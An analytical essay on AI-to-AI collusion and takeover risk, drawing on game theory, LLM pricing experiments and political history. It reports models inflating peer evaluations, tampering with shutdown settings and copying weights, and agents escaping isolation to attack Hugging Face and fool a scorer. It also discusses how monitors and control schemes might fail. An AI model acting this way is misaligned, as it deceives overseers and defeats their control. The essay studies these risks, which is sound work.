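The discount factor d has to be at least 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. More firms make collusion harder because each gets a smaller share, while a cheat can still take the whole market. The formula shows when collusion can last, but *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that theory of this kind does not predict which outcome real sellers will reach.

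A "period" here is the time the other firms need to notice cheating and respond. Shortening it raises the number of firms that can collude.

| Time to notice and respond | Most firms if next year counts half as much as this year | Most firms if next year counts 90% as much |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2 | 10 |
| One month | 17 | 114 |
| One day | 527 | 3,464 |

AIs that dealt with each other constantly, and had spare copies to monitor one another, might notice cheating within minutes. The number of rivals would then hardly limit collusion. But frequent dealings do not help sustain collusion if cheating stays hidden. Firms that trade every hour but take a year to discover a secret discount belong in the first row.

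### Reading a rival's code

Rivals who can read each other's code may not need repeated dealings to collude, as Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In one Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5 and its victim gets nothing. Each player submits a program, which can read the other player's program before it chooses. Both players submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, cheat." Both programs then cooperate, and a player who switched to a different program would get at most 1, because the other program would cheat.

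Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program cheats and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This kind of collusion works even if they play only once and care nothing about the future. It also works with any number of players, if each program cooperates only when all the others match it.

Requiring identical code is fragile, because one extra space would make the two programs cheat each other. A program could instead look for a proof that the other will cooperate, but nobody can yet prove much about how a large neural network will behave. Each AI would also need to know that its rival is running the code it has shown. The sealed chips that Petrie and colleagues designed to help governments trust each other might give AIs that assurance too. People could also inspect the code, though they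 would probably understand less of it than the AIs did.

### Impatience, secrecy and informers

Differences between the members make a cartel harder to sustain. In the cartel example, a member cooperates only if its share of the profit is at least 1 − d, where d is its discount factor. Five firms with a discount factor of 0.9 each need only 10 per cent of the profit, which leaves half of it to spare. If one firm has a discount factor of 0.5 instead, an equal share of 20 per cent is too little for it to cooperate, but the others can keep it in the cartel by giving it 50 per cent. If its discount factor is 0.3, it needs 70 per cent and the other four need 40 per cent between them, so no division works.

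Secrecy also makes collusion harder, because colluders that cannot see what the others are doing cannot punish them for cheating. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) models two sellers and finds that they must be more patient to collude when they have unequal access to market data. But secrecy between AIs might also keep people from discovering a plot.

Rewards for informers may be the most useful tool people have against collusion. Competition authorities in the United States and Europe let off the first member of a cartel to confess. Suppose ten AIs plot to take control from people. If nobody informs, the plot has an even chance of success, and if it succeeds the plotters will share everything equally. Each AI can expect 5 per cent of the total on average, so a guaranteed reward above 5 per cent should persuade a selfish member to inform. With two plotters,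 the reward would have to exceed 25 per cent.

Offering AIs rewards for reporting collusion would work only if they trusted people to deliver them. If an AI saw a 50% chance of receiving its reward, the reward would have to be twice as large as one it was sure to receive. Generous rewards would tempt AIs to invent plots, so people would need a way to check accusations. Where AIs serve governments, each government could order its AI to report any private approach from another AI. This would take little effort if the AI obeyed, but an AI that was already colluding would only pretend to obey.

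### Drexler's case for many varied systems

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that people can prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems. He was answering researchers who thought several such systems would inevitably act as one. His argument comes from his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence* and also appears in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. The argument concerns question-answering systems, which people could use to help make other AIs safe.

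Drexler would have several systems propose answers and others look for faults in those answers. Developers would train the systems differently, give them conflicting aims, and tell each only what its task required. Each system could communicate with only a few others. It would also handle every question with no memory of earlier ones, so it could not build up a record of returning favours.

A single honest critic could expose a false answer. If each of 20 critics independently had a 5 per cent chance of doing so, there would be a 36 per cent chance that all 20 would miss it. With 100 critics, that chance would fall to 0.6 per cent. But if the 100 were copies that always acted alike, it would be 95 per cent. Drexler accepts that people should sometimes treat copies as a single source.

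Adding more AI systems helps prevent a plot only if the plot needs all of them. Dictators often keep their inner circles small because a larger circle makes it easier for a rebel to find enough supporters. Suppose a plot needs five members and each AI independently has a 20 per cent chance of being willing to join. The chance of finding enough plotters is 0.03 per cent with five AIs and about 98 per cent with 50.

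Drexler's critics reply that systems much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate if they all gained from it, whatever obstacles people set up. Their goals would not have to match. Suppose two AIs expect people to shut them both down, but could together prevent this and then toss a coin for control of the world. Each would prefer an even chance of control to certain shutdown, unless it would give up its own chance of control just to keep the other from winning. Training two AIs to criticise each other does not necessarily make their goals that opposed.

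Drexler answers that the systems could also infer that they faced unfamiliar critics who might expose them. He adds that a few failed arrangements would not refute him, since he claims only that some would work. His logic is right, but people deciding whether to trust a particular arrangement need to know how likely it is to work. Language models also learn from much of the same text and are hard to isolate once they work over the internet. A less careful developer might also build a more unified system first.

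Even if Drexler is right, his argument gives little support to the claim that rival superintelligent powers would restrain each other. His list of conditions that favour collusion includes a small number of parties, free communication, and repeated dealings in which everyone can see what the others do. A world with four or five superintelligent powers would probably meet all these conditions, and nobody could make the powers stop talking to each other.

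### Language models that set prices

Most experimental evidence on collusion between AIs comes from simulated markets. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they wanted to know whether such agents would reach high prices without being told to collude. The agents soon did, although they could not communicate. Their written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices rose.

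Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, extended this to four sellers and to models from different companies, using a cheap model from each of four developers. Each market had four sellers using one model, two sellers using each of two models, or one seller using each of the four. Lee ran each of these 11 line-ups 20 times, for 200 periods each time. Each product cost 1.00 to make. Full competition would bring the price to 1.33, and a monopolist would charge 2.05. In the table, 0 per cent is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is a monopolist's profit.

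| Sellers | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% |
| One of each | 2% |

The GPT sellers did badly because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level, to an average of 2.62, and drove customers away. Markets with mixed models averaged 31 per cent and those with a single model 40 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So having different makers does not reliably prevent high prices. The market with one seller of each kind is more encouraging, but its result is not statistically significant after Lee's correction for testing seven mixtures.

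These sellers were not colluding quite as the theory describes. If three of them charged 2.05 and the fourth cut its price to 1.50, the fourth's profit would rise from 0.20 to 0.34 and the others' would fall to 0.08. The threat of lasting punishment should deter such a cut, but after the first 30 periods, Gemini lowered its price only 22 per cent of the time when a rival newly undercut it, and Claude only 18 per cent. A seller could often have undercut its rivals without an immediate response. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit, while describing the situation as stable cooperation. The high prices seem to come more from habit than from calculation, and a more capable seller might exploit its rivals' habits.

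Keppo and colleagues found that the number of sellers affected how far prices rose. They used DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit. Two sellers set prices 22 per cent above the competitive level, three set them 36 per cent above, four 11 per cent and five 3 per cent. Apart from the rise at three, this broadly fits the cartel formula. But Lee's four Claude sellers earned most of a monopolist's extra profit, so four AIs are not always too many to collude.

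Some differences between sellers also reduced collusion in these experiments. When one of two sellers pursued only immediate profit, the increase fell from 22 per cent to 10. When one had less information about its competitor's past prices, the increase fell to 7 per cent. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

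Bichler and colleagues found that the design of the agents could matter as much as the choice of model. Agents that saw their rivals' past prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high, even in a market where the cheapest seller took every sale. Other agents received summaries of their own profits and could revise their pricing only every 25 periods. When these agents faced each other, they moved towards competitive prices. This supports Drexler's view that people can make collusion harder by limiting what AIs see.

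Rules may need someone to enforce them. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which two AI models, acting as firms, decided how much to produce. Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did. Rival superintelligent powers would have no such outside enforcer. None of the sellers in these markets could destroy a competitor or earn a reward by exposing one, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether AIs would betray each other when much more was at stake.

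### Models that protect other models

Drexler's arrangement depends on critics that report what they find. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested something close to this. In one task, a model had to score another model's work, which was bad enough to deserve a low score. The scoring model had information that a low score would lead to the other's shutdown. In another task, the model had to move recent files off a server before the server was shut down and leave older files behind, including the other model's weights.

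All eight models tested sometimes protected another model without being asked, by inflating its scores, tampering with shutdown settings or copying its weights to safety. They did this more often for models that had cooperated with them before, up to 99 per cent of the time. A model that protects another in this way is a poor check on it, particularly if the two have worked together for years.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a 2026 replication on five of the models, confirmed that models generally protected another model more if they had cooperated with it before, but some rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this comparison protected the human about as much as they protected an AI, so they seem to have been reluctant to harm any colleague,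 rather than loyal to AIs. This somewhat eases the concern that AIs will side with each other against people, but the models' evaluations were still dishonest.

It is unclear whether this behaviour will fade as models improve. Larger Qwen models generally did it less. More reasoning reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 but increased it in Gemini 3 Flash. The tests also offered models nothing in return for helping a stranger's model. A superintelligent AI might protect a rival for a share of the proceeds, or expose it to gain an advantage, whether or not it felt any sympathy.

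### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to communicate. Researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

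The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group and generally wanted to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Over 90 per cent of the agents active on the board during the attack's rapid spread joined it.

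OpenAI had relied on these agents to work separately, though not to compete, so the incident is a warning for any plan that depends on keeping AIs from talking. It is much weaker evidence that rivals would collude, because about 95 per cent of the agents ran the same internal model and the rest were probably all GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Copies with shared goals may amount to one power, though these agents did not behave entirely like one. They overrode each other's decisions, and after one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages to prove who had sent them.

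OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances, which may explain part of their behaviour. The investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training. Agents trained by competing companies, with owners who wanted them to report each other, might have acted quite differently.

The investigators could not read all the records, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although some copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one. They could have run a small test of whether AIs from different makers expose each other by giving the same records to a rival company's model and comparing the two accounts.

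## What a balance among the strong does for the weak

Even if several superintelligent systems stayed separate, kept one another from taking over and never fought a ruinous war, people could still lose everything. Premise 6 is that the AIs' restraint of each other would protect humans too. History provides plenty of evidence about claims like this, because most states have been weak and lived among stronger ones.

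### Producers and customers

Waltz compared the great powers to the few large firms in an industry. Those firms benefit from stability, but their customers may do better when many firms compete and some go bankrupt. Waltz looked at stability from the firms' point of view because he wanted to know whether the great powers would last. That made sense for the citizens of a great power, who gained from its survival much as shareholders gain from a firm's.

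If AIs obey governments or companies, some people will be shareholders in this sense and everyone else will be a customer. If AIs act for themselves, all of humanity might be customers.

Customers do fairly well when firms can't simply take their money, because firms then have to offer something for it. Courts and police prevent such theft in a market, but nobody does under anarchy. People who owned land, power stations or chips and couldn't defend them would be worse off than customers, because rival systems could fight over that property instead of trading for it.

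### The partitions of Poland

Poland was in roughly that position in the eighteenth century. It was one of the largest states in Europe, but its central government was very weak, and it lay between Russia, Prussia and Austria. The Prussian king Frederick II wrote in his memoirs (excerpted in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The Division of Poland, 1772, 1793, 1795*) that Polish nobles alarmed by Russia's claims on their country asked the Turks for help. Russia and the Ottoman Empire soon went to war.

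Russia did so well in this war that Austria might have joined in to stop it, and Frederick did not want to be caught between them. According to EBSCO's *Partitioning of Poland*, he suggested that Russia take part of Poland instead of Ottoman territory near Austria, and that Prussia and Austria take matching shares. Maria Theresa of Austria objected on moral and political grounds, then accepted her share rather than let the other two have everything. Poland lost about a third of its people and almost a third of its land under the treaty of August 1772, according to an estimate from GHDI, an online archive of German history.

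The partition did keep the peace between the three powers. Suppose each had 100 units of strength and Poland had 30. If Russia had taken all 30, the others would have faced a neighbour with 130. If each had taken ten, all three would have had 110 and remained equal. The real shares were less even, and Austria got about twice as many new subjects as Russia. A balance of power limits how the strong divide up the weak, but it doesn't stop them from doing it.

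In 1791 Poland adopted a constitution that would have strengthened its government, and Russia invaded the following year. Prussia had promised in 1790 to defend Poland, but it refused to help and in 1793 joined Russia in a second partition. After a failed Polish uprising, Russia, Prussia and Austria took the rest of the country in 1795. People who tried to regain strength in a world of AIs might provoke the same reaction, and their protector might break its promise as Prussia did.

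Small nations had mixed fortunes under the European concert too. In 1814 a British commander promised the Genoese their old republic back, but the Congress of Vienna gave Genoa to the king of Sardinia. Prussia wanted all of Saxony, but Austria, Britain and France objected, so the Saxon king kept about three-fifths of his subjects. Belgium became independent because the powers preferred a neutral country there to a war over it. In Saxony and Belgium, rivalry among the strong helped the weak. The Genoese had as good a claim as the Belgians, but they lost because the powers wanted to strengthen Sardinia against France.

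### How states have died since 1816

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has counted such losses. By her definition, a state dies when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) reports that this happened about once every three years from 1816 to 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now. If there were typically 65 states, each had about a 0.5 per cent chance of dying in any year, or 40 per cent over a century. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period, according to the same paper. Her *State Death* notes that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist.

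*State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer, and neither can credibly promise not to, so one may take it even without wanting it for itself. Suppose two AIs, A and B, each control 45 per cent of the world's computing power and people control the other 10. If B seizes the human share, A will face a rival with 55 per cent. A can prevent this by seizing the share first, and B knows that. Each therefore has a reason to move first, even if both would have preferred to leave people alone. A singleton would have no rival to fear, although it could take the same computers whenever it liked.

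Fazal found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. Even strong states died, as Germany and Japan did under Allied occupation in 1945. Lemke's *How States Die* reached a similar conclusion from a much larger set of cases, including self-governing territories that other governments never recognised. His chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) also strongly supports the finding about buffers, and adds that buffer states are more likely to lose wars.

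After 1945 violent state death almost stopped. Fazal gives much of the credit to a norm against conquest, which the United States helped to write into the UN Charter and then to enforce. She also mentions nuclear weapons, as well as trade, which let countries get each other's resources without invading. Lemke is more doubtful about the norm in *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025). Looking only at the developing world, he finds no fall in violent deaths among sovereign states, which the norm was supposed to protect. He does find a fall among unrecognised territories, which is hard to explain if the norm was responsible.

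The reason conquest declined matters for people living among AIs. If it declined because wealth came to depend less on land, AIs that need land for power stations and data centres may still have a motive for it. If it declined because strong states enforced a rule against it, people would need strong AIs willing to take on the burden of enforcing such a rule for them. Fazal herself wrote in 2022 that protecting Ukraine's sovereignty was probably not worth a third world war. An AI that sincerely wished people well could likewise conclude that protecting them was not worth a major war.

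About half of the states destroyed by force have since been restored, often because their people resisted. Resistance works partly because an occupier needs the population to work, pay taxes or at least keep quiet, but an AI with its own robots might need none of this.

### Surviving by being useful

Weak states have often survived because a stronger state wanted them to. After Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, for example, a coalition led by the United States drove Iraqi forces out. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that people could likewise keep some influence as members of a coalition with AIs.

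People's influence would depend on how close the contest between the AIs was. Suppose AI A has 48 per cent of all strength, AI B has 44 and people have 8. Whichever side people join will have a majority, so both AIs have reason to seek their support. Now suppose the human share falls to 2 per cent while the AIs keep their relative strengths. A then has about 51 per cent and no longer needs allies. People could lose their leverage in this way without either AI doing anything to them.

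Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed a plan of this kind for countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, which may have no superintelligent system of their own. It argues that the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China, so they should insist on access to American AI in return, and be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if they don't get it. They might even demand devices that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

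Forethought expects this leverage to shrink as the leading country pulls ahead. Its fallback is for the weaker countries to demand, while they still can, that American superintelligence be built to refuse to help attack them. This would be a guarantee only if the United States could not retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. Americans would therefore have to hand over military power to a machine permanently. The plan would protect weak countries from a strong government by creating an AI that no government controlled, and everyone's safety would then depend on that AI's goals.

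Trade alone may not be enough to protect weak states. According to Fazal, African and Asian states that had only commercial treaties with the imperial powers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were more likely to lose their independence than states that hosted those powers' embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Sindh and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and later annexed both.

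### One friendly AI in ten

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also give an argument that does not depend on people being useful. Suppose each new AI has a one in ten chance of being friendly, meaning that its values match humanity's. If a single AI defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be friendly and will advocate for people.

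This assumes that the chances are independent. If every developer trains its AI in much the same way, the AIs may be nearly all friendly or nearly all unfriendly. A thousand AIs would then have the same one-in-ten chance of being friendly as a single AI. Even if the chances are independent, a handful of AIs may not be enough, since the chance that at least one of five is friendly is only 41 per cent.

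The friendly AIs must also be strong enough to matter. The table gives the chance that they are, assuming that all the AIs are equally strong and that each independently has a one-in-ten chance of being friendly.

| Number of AIs | If protecting people takes 5% of all strength | If it takes 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 7% |
| 100 | 98% | 0.001% |

With more AIs, the friendly share gets closer to a tenth. This is very good for people if a twentieth is enough to protect them, but very bad if it takes a quarter. So the argument depends on how hard people would be to protect. Protecting them from AIs that are merely indifferent to them might be easy, because people need only a small part of the world's resources. Protecting them from AIs that wanted the whole planet would be much harder.

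The last assumption concerns war between AIs, a risk people would run every year, whereas they would gamble on a single AI only once. Suppose 100 AIs give people a 98 per cent chance of having strong enough advocates, but each year there is a 2 per cent chance of a war that kills everyone. At first people would be much safer than under a single AI, but after about 113 years their chance of having survived would fall below 10 per cent. Having AI friends could also put people in danger, because another AI could threaten them to get concessions from those friends.

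But the one-in-ten chance need not stay fixed. If an unfriendly AI could not take over, developers could study what had gone wrong and do better with the next one, which they could not do under an unfriendly singleton. This chance to learn from failures seems to me a better reason to prefer several AIs than the law of large numbers, though it only applies if people are still building the AIs.

### Whether AIs would keep a law for humans

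The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about whether AIs share their values. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among far more capable AIs to retiring abroad. A retiree has few skills to offer and doesn't much care what the locals believe, as long as they respect property. Hanson argues that people could live comfortably on their investments if AIs kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to people. Even if people's share of wealth fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, a thousandfold growth in the economy would leave them ten times richer, provided that AIs had not bid up the price of land and energy.

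A LessWrong post, *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, explains why selfish AIs might keep such a law. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority first, and risks punishment if somebody reports the plot. Members of the majority also have to wonder who will be robbed next. If ten equal AIs owned 90 per cent of everything and people owned the other 10, robbing people would raise each AI's share from 9 per cent to 10. But each AI would do better to leave people alone if the precedent gave it more than a one in ten chance of losing everything later. People may be safer with a smaller share, because if they owned only 1 per cent, a chance of more than one in a hundred would be enough to protect them.

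The same post points out that this reasoning is weak when there is an obvious line between the robbers and the robbed, because nobody on the robbers' side needs to fear the precedent. The line between humans and AIs is about as obvious as one could draw. The post suggests blurring it with many different kinds of AI, mixtures of human and machine, and one set of laws for all of them. It also concedes that a few very powerful agents could organise a takeover more easily than millions could, which is a serious problem if there are only four or five superintelligent systems.

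In the nineteenth century, European empires had a working law among themselves and denied its protection to people they called uncivilised. *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) shows that they took no colonial territory from each other by force from 1815 to 1914. During the same period they conquered much of Africa and Asia. In 1914 some colonial officials and settlers tried to keep the First World War out of Africa, partly because they feared that fighting each other would encourage the people they ruled to rebel. So AIs could need law among themselves, as Hanson supposes, and still not extend it to humans.

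Wei Dai argues in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge will have no reason to keep the peace among themselves through law, much less through the same law that protects people. Trying to preserve human institutions for AIs to use would then be futile. He adds that even a comfortable retirement for humanity would leave nearly all the universe's resources to goals that people may not share.

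Dai's reply is convincing if mergers are easy, but less so if they are slow or rare. Goettlich's evidence is a problem for Hanson either way. Hanson could answer that people should write the law before AIs become powerful, and make their own property rights hard to separate from everyone else's. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he suggests contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties, which he thinks is far easier than proving that no later AI will have bad values. A commenter there objects that property is only a convention.

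Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask what AIs would gain from the law. They argue that under present law, people and AIs are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side does best by permanently disabling the other. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that AIs would have something to lose in a conflict. This could work well while AIs still want things from people and courts can still enforce judgments. Once neither is true, an AI's legal rights against people would be worth little to it, because it could take what it wanted anyway.

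### What friendliness costs

Competition could also wear down friendliness over time. Suppose two systems, A and B, start equal in size. A spends everything on growth and doubles in every period. B spends a twentieth of its resources on people and grows by a factor of 1.9. After 20 periods, B is some 376,000 times larger than when it started but only 36 per cent of A's size (0.95²⁰), so its growth does not help it much if A decides to attack.

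B could avoid most of this loss by spending a fixed amount on people in every period, such as a twentieth of its starting resources, instead of a fixed share.

| Periods | B relative to A, spending a fixed share | B relative to A, spending a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 90% |

B falls behind only in the first few periods, because supporting people soon takes a trivial share of its resources. A friendly AI could therefore keep people alive and well without losing the competition, as long as they didn't ask for a constant share of the proceeds. It could also put off larger gifts until the competition was over, though people would have to trust it to remember to give them.

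Other things could limit B's disadvantage. It will stop compounding once A and B have used all the resources within reach. Early on, an AI that looks after people might recover the resources this takes, if chip owners prefer to lend it their chips. The AIs could also agree that each will spend the same share of its resources on people, so that none falls behind by doing so, but someone would have to check that they kept the agreement.

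None of this helps if friendly AIs become less friendly. B might notice that it was losing and design a successor that cared a little less about people, and the successor might do the same. Similarly, if an AI served a government, ministers who saw a rival country growing faster might cut the spending themselves, though voters could stop them as long as their votes still counted.
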